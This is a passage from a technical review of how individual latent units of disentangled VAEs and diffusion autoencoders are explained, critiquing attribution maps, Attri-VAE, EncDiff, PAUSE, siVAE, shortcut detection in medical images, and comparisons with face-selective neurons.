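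Liu and colleagues show maps for squares, ovals and hearts that look more separate than FactorVAE's. However, they chose the units with the strongest and second-strongest responses and do not name a factor for either. The maps must also be coarse if they come from a late layer, because the encoder shrinks the image to 4 by 4 cells and then to a single cell.

### When two factors need the same pixels

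In the 2022 experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar varied β and found that a higher value did not reliably separate the maps. Liu and colleagues instead changed the pressure on the maps and measured disentanglement, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Both findings can be true. Ordinary training may rarely produce separate maps at any β, and a penalty that separates them might still improve the code. The two teams also used different kinds of map, so their results are not directly comparable.

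It is less clear why separating the maps should help. In the earlier example of a white bar on a line of ten pixels, the entangled code had the separate maps. Ignoring signs, the map at each end of the bar is 0.5 for the centre unit and 1 for the length unit, which gives an overlap loss of 2 × 1/3, or 0.67. The units for the first and last white pixels have a loss of 0, so the penalty favours the entangled code.

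FactorVAE's penalty on total correlation can counteract this. If the centre and length are independent and have the same standard deviation, the positions of the first and last white pixels have a correlation of 0.6. By the formula for normal variables, their total correlation is about 0.22 nats. FactorVAE's best setting on dSprites gave total correlation a weight of 40, which adds 8.9 to the entangled code's loss. All else being equal, the overlap loss would outweigh this penalty only if λ were above about 13. Liu and colleagues do not state their λ.

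This protection depends on the data. If the length's standard deviation is twice the centre's, the positions of the two ends are uncorrelated. The total correlation penalty then barely counteracts the overlap loss, and even a small λ could make training favour the entangled code.

An encoder may also be able to separate the maps without mixing the factors. For an upright square, it could compute horizontal position from the top edge and size from the length of the left edge. Each unit would still track one factor, and the two maps would overlap only at the corner where those edges meet. The maps would show which edges the encoder uses, but a reader could not infer from them which unit encodes size.

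If separate maps caused the higher score, the models with the least overlap should be the best disentangled, at least among those with the same settings. Testing this would require the overlap and the disentanglement score of each trained model. Liu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Penalties on untidy maps

The overlap loss is one example of an attribution prior, a penalty that training applies to the model's attributions. Erion and colleagues proposed the general method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, the work that introduced expected gradients. The user decides what a good map should look like, writes a formula Ω that is large for bad maps, and minimises

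L = L_model + λ · Ω(maps)

For example, Ω could penalise scattered scores or sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggested trying this on latent units. Training then takes more computation, because the software has to compute the maps and differentiate them with respect to the encoder's weights.

The earlier example of the bar on pixels 4 to 7 shows what a smoothness penalty does. One encoder finds the length from the two ends, and its map is (1, 0, 0, 1) across the bar. Another counts the white pixels, and its map is (1, 1, 1, 1). The differences between neighbouring pixels, including the black ones beside the bar, add up to 4 for the first map and 2 for the second. The penalty therefore favours the encoder that counts, although both encoders return the same length for every bar.

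Real encoders have even more freedom, because recovering the codes correctly leaves most of a unit's gradient map undetermined. The penalty can therefore make the map tidier without reducing disentanglement, but the tidiness may reflect only the penalty.

Pariza and colleagues directly tested attribution priors on latent units with the smoothness penalty described earlier, but they used MNIST, where the true factors are unknown. Repeating the experiment on dSprites could show whether smoother maps make it easier to identify a unit's factor.

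### Tying units to labels

With labels, we can decide before training what a unit stands for. *Attri-VAE* (Cetin, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) did this with MRI scans of the heart, assigning each chosen attribute, such as the volume of the left ventricle, to one latent unit of a β-VAE.

For attribute a and its unit z, the extra loss compares every pair of images i and j in a training batch:

L_AR = average of | tanh(10 · (z_i − z_j)) − sign(a_i − a_j) |

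Suppose heart i has the larger ventricle, so the sign is +1. If its unit value is 0.3 higher than the other heart's, the hyperbolic tangent is 0.995 and the loss for the pair is 0.005. If the value is 0.3 lower, the loss is 1.995. The loss therefore pushes the unit to rank hearts by ventricle volume, but it doesn't require equal steps in volume to produce equal steps in the unit. Pati and Lerch developed this loss, and Cetin and colleagues later combined it with a classifier that predicts from the code whether a patient has had a heart attack.

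They used 100 scans from a public data set called EMIDEC, 70 for training and 30 for testing. The model had 64 latent units. In one version, seven of these had assigned attributes, four describing the heart's shape and function and three describing the patient. To measure whether a single unit was enough to predict its attribute, they used an interpretability score with a maximum of 1. They also swept each unit through a range of values and looked at the decoded images:

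| Attribute | Score, Attri-VAE | Score, β-VAE | Visible change when the unit varies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle volume | 0.89 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Heart muscle volume | 0.93 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Wall thickness | 0.95 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Age | 0.93 | 0.12 | No |
| Gender | 0.98 | 0.19 | No |
| Tobacco use | 0.70 | 0.19 | No |

Most of the benefit comes from the attribute loss. Without the classifier, the average score for these attributes and ejection fraction was still 0.86, compared with 0.11 for the β-VAE. MIG rose from 0.02 for the β-VAE to 0.60 for the full model, but Cetin and colleagues acknowledge that other units still contain a good deal of information about the attributes. A map of the assigned unit may therefore miss some of the pixels the encoder uses to infer the attribute.

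The gender unit had the highest score in the table, yet changing it had no visible effect on the image. The encoder put gender into the unit, but the decoder barely used it. Cetin and colleagues suggest that the attribute loss does not control attributes with only two values well. They also point out that age and similar attributes are inseparable from the heart's shape and the brightness of the scan, so varying one while holding everything else fixed may be unrealistic.

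Cetin and colleagues made the maps using the attention method of Liu and colleagues without the overlap loss. The maps for shape attributes tended to highlight the regions that changed most as the unit varied, such as the side of the image where the ventricle grew. A second version of the model used attributes computed from the scans, including measures of texture. Its texture maps had fewer highlighted areas. One highlighted dark patches in the heart muscle, but Cetin and colleagues found another hard to interpret or validate.

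These observations were made by eye. The data set includes expert outlines of the ventricle and the heart muscle, so Cetin and colleagues could have measured how much of each map fell in the right structure. They call for further work on the reliability of the maps and for evaluation by human experts.

With labels, there is no need to guess a factor from a map. The map can instead show where the encoder detects an attribute that already has a name, as Brocki and Chung's concept maps do.

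The drawback is that someone has to choose and measure the attributes. In this model, 57 of the 64 units had no attribute assigned to them. Cetin and colleagues warn that if the chosen attributes are strongly correlated, a unit may not follow its own attribute consistently. It is also uncertain how well the units transfer to other scans. The classifier's best accuracy fell from 0.97 on EMIDEC to 0.58 on another data set, in which half the patients were healthy. The second set contained a different type of MRI scan, which may account for much of the fall.

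### Maps from cross-attention

Some diffusion models produce a map for each unit without an attribution method. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement*, took the idea from image generators that work from text. In those models, the word "dog" tends to have its strongest influence where the dog appears. Their model, EncDiff, replaces the words with latent units:

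1. An encoder turns the image into 20 numbers, the latent units.
2. A small network for each unit turns its number into a list of 32 numbers, called a token.
3. The decoder starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each position in its internal grid, it computes a matching score for every token.
4. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The decoder uses these weights to mix information from the tokens at that position.

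The fourth step is called cross-attention. A unit's map consists of its weights at all positions. If a unit has a matching score of 3 at some position and the other 19 units have scores of 0, its weight there is 0.51 and theirs are 0.026 each.

These maps come from the decoder, so they do not show which pixels the encoder reads. Their weights show how much each token contributes to the mixture, whereas the decoder maps described earlier show how much each output pixel changes when a unit changes. A collapsed unit could have a large weight even though it contributes the same information for every image.

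The weights also have to sum to 1 at every position, so a high weight for one unit leaves less for the others. If three units for an object's colour, shape and size matter equally at a position, none can have a weight above a third. This constraint alone may make the maps look more separate.

Jun, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Disentangled Representations*, tried to make such units easier to interpret. They noticed that EncDiff's unit for object colour did not separate the colours cleanly, so a value from the "red" region could produce a blue object. Their method groups each unit's values into clusters during training and moves each value slightly towards the centre of its cluster. They also randomly switch off some of the decoder's skip connections, shortcuts that carry image detail past its middle layers, to make it rely more on the units. (Each of their "units" is a list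 of 32 numbers, which they reduce with principal component analysis before scoring.)

The most recent of these models is SteeringDRL, which Rasal and colleagues introduced in 2026. It replaces the skip connections with gates that start almost closed, and it limits the range of noise levels early in training. These are the average scores of the three models, with a TC-VAE for comparison:

| Model | Shapes3D, FactorVAE score | Shapes3D, DCI | MPI3D, FactorVAE score | MPI3D, DCI |
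|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC-VAE | 0.873 | 0.613 | 0.179 | 0.237 |
| EncDiff | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.872 | 0.685 |
| EncDiff, retrained by Rasal and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.670 |
| Jun and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.627 |
| SteeringDRL, 20 units | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.870 | 0.690 |

On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the β-VAE scored 0.088 on TAD, a disentanglement score for data with labelled attributes. EncDiff scored 0.638, and Jun and colleagues' model scored 0.954. Image quality also improved, with FID falling from 99.8 for the β-VAE to 14.8 for EncDiff and 12.0 for Jun and colleagues' model. FID measures the difference between generated and real images, so lower is better.

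All three diffusion models score far higher than the TC-VAE, but the differences among them are small and depend on the score. When Rasal and colleagues retrained EncDiff with ten units instead of 20, its DCI on Shapes3D fell to 0.83. SteeringDRL's fell to 0.93 with the same reduction. The ten-unit SteeringDRL had a FactorVAE score of 0.99 but a MIG of only 0.35. For many factors, a second unit must therefore carry a substantial share of the information, so the best unit's map is only part of the explanation.

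Cross-attention alone does not disentangle the units. When Yang and colleagues kept it but replaced the diffusion model with an ordinary decoder, the DCI on Shapes3D fell from 0.969 to 0.178. It was 0.637 when they kept the diffusion model and removed cross-attention. The model with the ordinary decoder also has a map for every unit, so having a map is not evidence that a unit has a clear meaning.

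### Were the maps tested?

The main papers on EncDiff and on Jun and colleagues' model show the cross-attention maps but do not score them. Yang and colleagues describe an excellent match between units and regions on Shapes3D, citing the wall and floor as examples. These are the easiest cases because each affects its own region, whereas the object's colour, shape and size all affect the same one. Jun and colleagues report that their maps highlight the right regions but are broader on MPI3D, where objects appear in many orientations.

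Rasal and colleagues trained a small diffusion autoencoder 25 times on Shapes3D, changing only the random seed, and compared the maps of the better and worse disentangled runs. Some runs learned to reconstruct images accurately before they disentangled the factors, and these ended with lower disentanglement scores despite similar image quality. In the better disentangled group, several units had maps that highlighted distinct regions, and together the maps matched all the true factors. The maps in the other group were diffuse.

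This is the best evidence that stronger disentanglement can produce clearer maps. Unlike the 2022 experiment, it compares models by their disentanglement scores and keeps the training objective fixed. But the comparison is visual. The maps come from a single layer with 8 by 8 positions, at one noise level, and are smoothed for display. Rasal and colleagues could have tested the relationship across all 25 runs by scoring how concentrated each map is.

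They suggest that skip connections cause the diffuse maps. If the decoder can get image detail through these connections, it relies less on the units. Switching them all off raised MIG from 0.40 to 0.44 but lowered DCI from 0.93 to 0.91, and the reconstruction error became almost 80 times as large. Randomly switching some of them off, as Jun and colleagues do, gave a DCI of 0.89. These differences in disentanglement are small compared with the spread across seeds, so the explanation remains tentative.

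The maps had a proper numerical test only when the components stood for whole objects. Rasal and colleagues also trained a version of SteeringDRL that represents each object by a list of numbers called a slot and assigns pixels to slots. On ClevrTex, a set of computer-generated scenes with textured objects, they compared the slots' regions with the true outlines. The overlap averaged 68 per cent of the combined area, compared with 56 per cent for an earlier model. The slots can therefore locate objects, but each slot combines an object's colour, shape and size, so its map cannot distinguish them.

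The approaches differ in what they require and in how their developers identified the factors:

| Approach | What it needs | Evidence about the maps | Source of the factor names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap loss | A new loss | Judged by eye | None given |
| Smoothness penalty on MNIST | A new loss | Correlations between maps, and judged by eye | None given |
| Attri-VAE | Labels and a new loss | Judged by eye | Labels |
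| EncDiff | A new architecture | Judged by eye | Swapping units between images |
| Jun and colleagues | A new architecture and changes to training | Judged by eye | Swapping units between images |
| SteeringDRL, factors | A new architecture and changes to training | Judged by eye | Swapping units between images |
| SteeringDRL, objects | A new architecture and changes to training | Compared with true outlines | Not applicable |

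When a figure already labels a cross-attention map "wall colour", readers can easily see that the wall is bright and conclude that the map reveals the factor. A fair test would remove the labels and ask people to match the maps to the six factors of Shapes3D. Guessing would get one right on average. Someone who recognised only the maps for wall and floor colour and guessed the other four would average three, so a convincing score would have to be well above three.

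## What have explanations of single units been used for, and were they checked?

Researchers have explained single units to find genes involved in disease, look for flaws in medical image classifiers, study how brains represent faces, and relate a material's structure to its behaviour. In most of these studies, a unit's name came from a database or a latent traversal, and researchers used attribution scores only afterwards, to rank the units or help confirm the name.

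The strongest checks compared an explanation with an answer the researchers already knew, such as a treatment cells had received or a colour cue planted in the training images. In other cases, the main evidence is that someone found the explanation plausible.

### Units that stand for biological pathways

A gene's expression is how actively a cell is using it. Biologists measure the expression of thousands of genes in each cell and often compress the results with a VAE. Each gene is one input value, like a pixel in an image, but the scores are easier to interpret than those for images because every gene has a name and always occupies the same position in the input.

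In *PAUSE*, Janizek, Spiro and colleagues (2023) mostly studied VAEs whose units are named before training. These models consist of modules, one for each biological pathway (a set of genes that work together). Each module connects only to the genes that a database lists for its pathway, so a unit for interferon signalling receives no input from other genes. A model may have hundreds of such units, and the user wants to know which of them matter in a particular data set.

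Janizek and colleagues rank the units by using Integrated Gradients to attribute the reconstruction error to them. The inputs are the units, the output is the decoder's squared error, and the baseline is a code such as all zeros. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so the scores sum to the change in error from the baseline to the real code. If the error is 10 at the baseline and 4 for the real code, the scores sum to −6, and a unit with a score of −3 accounts for half of the improvement. They then rank the units by their average scores over all cells.

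These scores can differ in sign, although Janizek and colleagues write that they should all have the same sign because more information about a pathway should never increase the error. Suppose a gene with an expression of 1 belongs to two pathways, and the decoder predicts its expression by adding their units, which are 2 and −1. The prediction is exact, while setting both units to the baseline of zero gives an error of 1. Integrated Gradients gives the units scores of −2 and +1. Judging by its score, the second unit seems to increase the error, but setting it alone to zero would raise the error from 0 to 1. Pathways in the database do overlap, so the ranking could undervalue some units.

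The ranking still did well in tests. Janizek and colleagues replaced units with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how fast the reconstruction error grew. On three data sets, it grew faster with their ranking than with rankings by KL divergence, by each unit's variance, or by a classifier trained on labels. This test does intervene on the units, but it somewhat favours their method because the ranking also uses reconstruction error. In an ordinary VAE without modules, KL divergence also did quite well, which supports using it as a quick check for collapsed units.

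Another test used blood cells, some treated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. The VAE had no access to the treatment labels, but the method placed interferon alpha/beta signalling among the top ten of 200 pathways. A classifier that did have the labels also ranked it in the top ten.

In these tests, the units already had names from the database. To see whether attributions could identify an unnamed unit, Janizek and colleagues removed the modules related to interferon and added one with four units connected to every gene. They scored each gene's contribution to each of these new units with ordinary Integrated Gradients. Each unit's 50 highest-scoring genes were significantly enriched for pathways that interferon-β is known to affect. When they instead removed a cell-division pathway unrelated to the treatment, as a control, they found no significant enrichment.

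This is good evidence that attributions can reveal what unnamed units encode when the inputs have meaningful names. But because the scores linked all four units to the treatment, the test does not show that they can be used to distinguish one unit's role from another's.

An experiment on T cells came closer to that. Some of the cells had received antibodies that activate them, and the model had four units for the relevant signalling pathway. The same two genes, PTPRC and PTPN22, had the largest scores for all four units, so the explanations would have looked much alike without the signs of the scores. The signs show that PTPRC raises unit 1 and PTPN22 lowers it, so their effects cancel in cells that express both genes, whereas both genes lower unit 2.

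Janizek and colleagues compared the two units with the treatment, excluding cells with missing readings for these genes. Unit 2 separated activated cells from the others (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), while unit 1 did not (p = 0.34). The two units are like the centre and length units of the white bar, which depend on the same two pixels in different ways.

They also applied the method to brain tissue from several studies of Alzheimer's disease. The highest-ranked unit belonged to oxidative phosphorylation, a process that supplies cells with energy. Four of this unit's 20 highest-scoring genes encode parts of Complex I, a group of proteins involved in that process.

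To test this finding, they used worms that produce human amyloid-β, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and become paralysed as they age. Reducing the activity of 13 worm genes that correspond to Complex I genes delayed the paralysis. In half the cases, the delay was longer than that from reducing the activity of daf-2, a gene whose suppression was already known to protect these worms.

This supports further study of Complex I, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation of the unit, because the 13 genes represented Complex I as a whole, not just its four high-scoring genes. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring genes from the same pathway would have tested the attributions better. Janizek and colleagues also acknowledge that Complex I might not contribute to the damage, since reducing its activity could instead trigger a protective response.

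### Learning the scores during training

Choi, Li and Quon (2023), in *siVAE*, built a model that learns how strongly each gene is associated with each unit, so the user does not need a separate attribution method. It has two encoder-decoder pairs. One gives each cell c a code z_c, as usual, and the other gives each gene f a code v_f of the same length. The entries of v_f are called loadings. A penalty in the training loss encourages the expression of gene f in cell c to be close to

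Σ_k v_fk · z_ck

If this held exactly, raising unit k by 1 would change the expression of gene f by v_fk, so the loadings would be the decoder map. The penalty has a small weight, so the decoder can also learn nonlinear effects.

Choi and colleagues compared the loadings of a two-unit model with three attribution methods on 177,376 fetal liver cells. The methods were saliency maps, gradient times input, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network. The median rank correlation with the loadings was 0.73 across the three methods and 0.98 for DeepLIFT alone. Gene Relevance, an older method for interpreting cell codes, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the three attribution methods.

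Choi and colleagues trust the attribution methods too much by treating them as a gold standard. The results show that the loadings are a good substitute for DeepLIFT, but not that either is correct. The penalty also creates some of the agreement by pushing the decoder towards a form in which the loadings are its derivatives.

Simulated data allowed a more independent check, because the groups of genes that varied together were known. The model gave similar codes to genes from the same group and placed unconnected genes near zero. This supports the gene codes as a whole, but not the meaning of any one unit. If we rotate the cell codes and gene codes together, all the sums above stay the same, so the penalty does not favour any particular axes.

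The main advantage of siVAE is speed on very large data sets. A decoder may have 20 units and 28,000 genes. Reverse-mode differentiation, the usual kind, needs one pass for each output gene, while forward mode needs one for each unit. These are the approximate times that Choi and colleagues measured:

| Method | Time per unit | Time per 10,000 input features |
|---|---|---|
| siVAE | 11 minutes | 4 minutes |
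| Saliency map, reverse mode | 2 minutes | 23 hours |
| Gradient times input, reverse mode | 8 minutes | 23 hours |
| DeepLIFT | 20 minutes | 70 hours |
| Saliency map, forward mode | 4 hours | 1 minute |
| Gradient times input, forward mode | 4 hours | 1 minute |

siVAE took 2.5 days on a dataset of 1.3 million brain cells and 27,998 genes. Extrapolating from shorter runs, Choi and colleagues estimated that training an ordinary VAE and running the fastest attribution method would have taken about twice as long. For a dSprites model with ten units, forward mode needs only ten passes per image, so speed is no reason to avoid attribution.

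Choi and colleagues also found that attributions from siVAE's encoder disagreed strongly with those from its decoder, and concluded that users should explain only the decoder. This is sensible for finding which genes change with a unit, but finding which genes determine the unit's value requires explaining the encoder. Janizek and colleagues took their gene scores from the encoder, so decoder attributions for the same units might have produced a different list of genes.

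### Shortcuts in medical images

A classifier can score well by using a shortcut, a cue that happens to go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, used disentangled units to look for such cues. They trained a TC-VAE with ten units, froze its encoder and trained a small classifier on the units. They then computed three sets of attributions:

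- from the image to the prediction, as in an ordinary saliency map
- from the units to the prediction, to find the units that matter most
- from the image to each unit, to check the name that a person gave the unit after looking at its traversal.

The attributions came from expected gradients and occlusion maps. An occlusion map shows how much the output changes when each small square of the image is covered in turn.

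On MNIST, traversals suggested that unit 2 encoded stroke thickness and unit 10 encoded slant. The saliency maps fitted these names. For thickness, white pixels had positive scores and the empty space around the digit had negative ones. For slant, the map was X-shaped, with opposite signs along its two diagonals. But Klein and colleagues already had the names when they interpreted the maps, so the fit does not show that someone could have worked out the names from the maps alone.

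Klein and colleagues ran a more demanding test on a set of coloured digits. They planted a shortcut by always giving each of three digits its own hue. Unit 7 captured both hue and digit, most of the other units collapsed, and the classifier relied almost entirely on unit 7. When they added images that broke the link between hue and digit, the encoder captured more features and the classifier began to use them.

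All the classifiers had 100 per cent accuracy on ordinary validation images, so those images could not reveal the shortcut. On images with new combinations of features, accuracy was higher when a larger share of the training images broke the link. This result confirms the diagnosis without using attributions.

The pixel map of unit 7 added little here. Hue and digit always went together in the training images, so nothing required the model to separate them. The classifier's reliance on unit 7 does not show whether it was using hue or digit, which only a test on digits in new colours could determine.

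The findings on real medical images are less certain. One data set contained retinal cross-sections from healthy people and from patients with one of three diseases. Scans of the same patient often had the same cropped edge, which could reveal who the patient was and therefore the diagnosis. The ordinary saliency map of one healthy patient's scan highlighted the top and bottom of the image, as if the classifier used these edges.

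Traversals linked the cropped edge mainly to unit 5 and partly to unit 1, but units 2 and 3 mattered most for the prediction. Klein and colleagues interpreted these units as encoding the brightness and contrast of a retinal layer and the curvature of the retina. They concluded that the classifier did not use the cropped edges.

This conclusion is too firm. The other units behaved differently on a scan with a large cropped edge, so information about the edge may not be limited to unit 5. Across 200 scans, the most important unit was 9, not 2 or 3. An easy, direct test of the conclusion would be to add cropped edges to scans that lack them and see whether the predictions change.

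In an example from Klein and colleagues, a classifier mistook a mole for melanoma, and the units for lesion size and skin brightness contributed most to the error. They leave it to an expert to decide whether the classifier relied on either feature as a shortcut. These explanations, like Cetin and colleagues' maps of the heart, depend on someone judging them reasonable.

The method also missed a shortcut that other researchers had already found. Classifiers that detected COVID-19 in a set of chest X-rays had relied on small text markers in the images. No unit in Klein and colleagues' model captured these markers, probably because the markers add so little to reconstruction quality. Finding no shortcut among the units is therefore weak evidence that a different classifier, trained directly on the images, doesn't use one.

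Freezing the units to explain the classifier also lowers its accuracy. In an experiment with labels for about 2 per cent of the retinal scans, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the classes) was 55 per cent with β = 4 and 60 per cent with β = 1. It rose to 83 per cent when training could also change the encoder, but that training no longer keeps the units disentangled.

### Comparing units with neurons

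Units can also be compared with something outside the model. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, compared the units of β-VAEs with single neurons in two macaques. They used existing recordings of 159 neurons in a brain area that responds to faces, taken while the monkeys looked at 2,100 photographs. They trained the β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs.

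A neuron's alignment score comes from a regression that predicts its firing rate from all of a model's units. The score is high if one unit has nearly all the weight and low if many units share it equally. The comparison does not involve a saliency map, and a neuron and a unit can be aligned even if they depend on different parts of the face.

The β-VAE had a higher average alignment score than every other model they tested, including:

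- a plain autoencoder and a plain VAE
- principal component analysis and independent component analysis
- VGG, a network trained with labels to recognise faces
- the Active Appearance Model, a largely hand-built model of faces that had been the best account of these neurons.

Its units aligned with the neurons about as well as similarly sized groups of real neurons did.

When Higgins and colleagues replaced the real neurons with random mixtures of them, alignment with the β-VAE's units fell sharply. The β-VAE had therefore found axes close to those of individual neurons, not just a code with similar information.

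They also scored 400 β-VAEs with UDR, which measures disentanglement without labels. Better disentangled models had higher alignment, with a correlation of 0.96. The relationship also held among models with the same β. Crabbé and van der Schaar's saliency map experiment did not include this comparison.

As a final test, Higgins and colleagues tried to reconstruct 62 faces that the models had not seen in training. They matched each unit to one neuron, predicted the unit's value from that neuron's firing rate, and passed the predicted code to the decoder. The β-VAE needed 12 neurons, compared with 27 for the plain VAE and 30 for the autoencoder. People judged its images better than the autoencoder's and comparable to the plain VAE's. The predicted values were also closer to the units' real values for the β-VAE than for any other model.

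This is strong evidence that the units correspond to something in the brain, at least for well-aligned photographs of faces, but much weaker evidence that names such as "smile" or "gender" are correct. Higgins and colleagues showed traversals of 11 units to 300 people, who chose labels from 17 options. On average, only 32 per cent agreed on a unit's label, compared with 12 per cent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11 per cent for one unit to 71 per cent for another. When people disagree about what a unit represents, matching it to a neuron does little to explain what the neuron responds to.

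Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*, tested such names more directly. They trained a 24-unit FactorVAE on CelebA, named the units by looking at traversals, and agreed on names for 16. Eight of these names described properties that help identify a person, such as skin tone and face width, and the other eight described properties that do not, such as lighting and smiling.

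They then used brain scans of four people to work out which of two faces a person had seen. The eight units named for identity did almost as well as all 24, while the eight named for other properties did worst. We would have little reason to expect this difference if the names were largely wrong. The test supports the division into two groups, but it would not have detected a mix-up between, say, skin tone and face width.

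### Structures in a ferroelectric film

A ferroelectric material has a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships*, studied a film of lead titanate in which the polarisation forms small regions called domains. The polarisation points up or down through the film in c-domains and lies in the plane of the film in a-domains.

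A fine probe scanned the film, and a VAE compressed each small patch of the resulting image into ten units, with a separate variable for the patch's rotation. A second network then used the units to predict properties of the film, such as the voltage needed to reverse its polarisation. The attributions here show how the units contribute to the prediction of a measured property, not how pixels contribute to a unit.

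To interpret a unit, Slautin and colleagues plotted its value at every point of the film. Some units changed slowly across the film, which they attributed to the large c-domain regions. Others changed over short distances, as the densely packed a-domains do. They could link the c-domains to particular units, but information about the a-domains was spread over several.

The second network's attention weights and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, provided two measures of each unit's importance. Both ranked the slowly varying units highest for loop bias, a shift in the voltages at which the polarisation reverses. This agrees with the physics, because c-domains of opposite polarisation can have different built-in electric fields, which shift the loop.

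Single-unit scores are less useful for the a-domains. If four units share the information about a structure, each may seem unimportant even when the structure matters most. Adding their scores would help, but the user would first have to know which units belong together.

Slautin and colleagues tested the importance scores on simulated data. They generated spectra with three peaks and trained a network to predict the height of the first. The position that the attention weights highlighted correlated with the peak's true position at 0.97, compared with 0.45 for SHAP. But this network took the spectra directly as input, so the test does not show whether the names given to the VAE's units are right. Those names are based on the plots of the film and on agreement with known physics. Changing one of the slowly varying units and decoding the result would show whether that unit reverses the c-domains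 without disturbing the a-domains.
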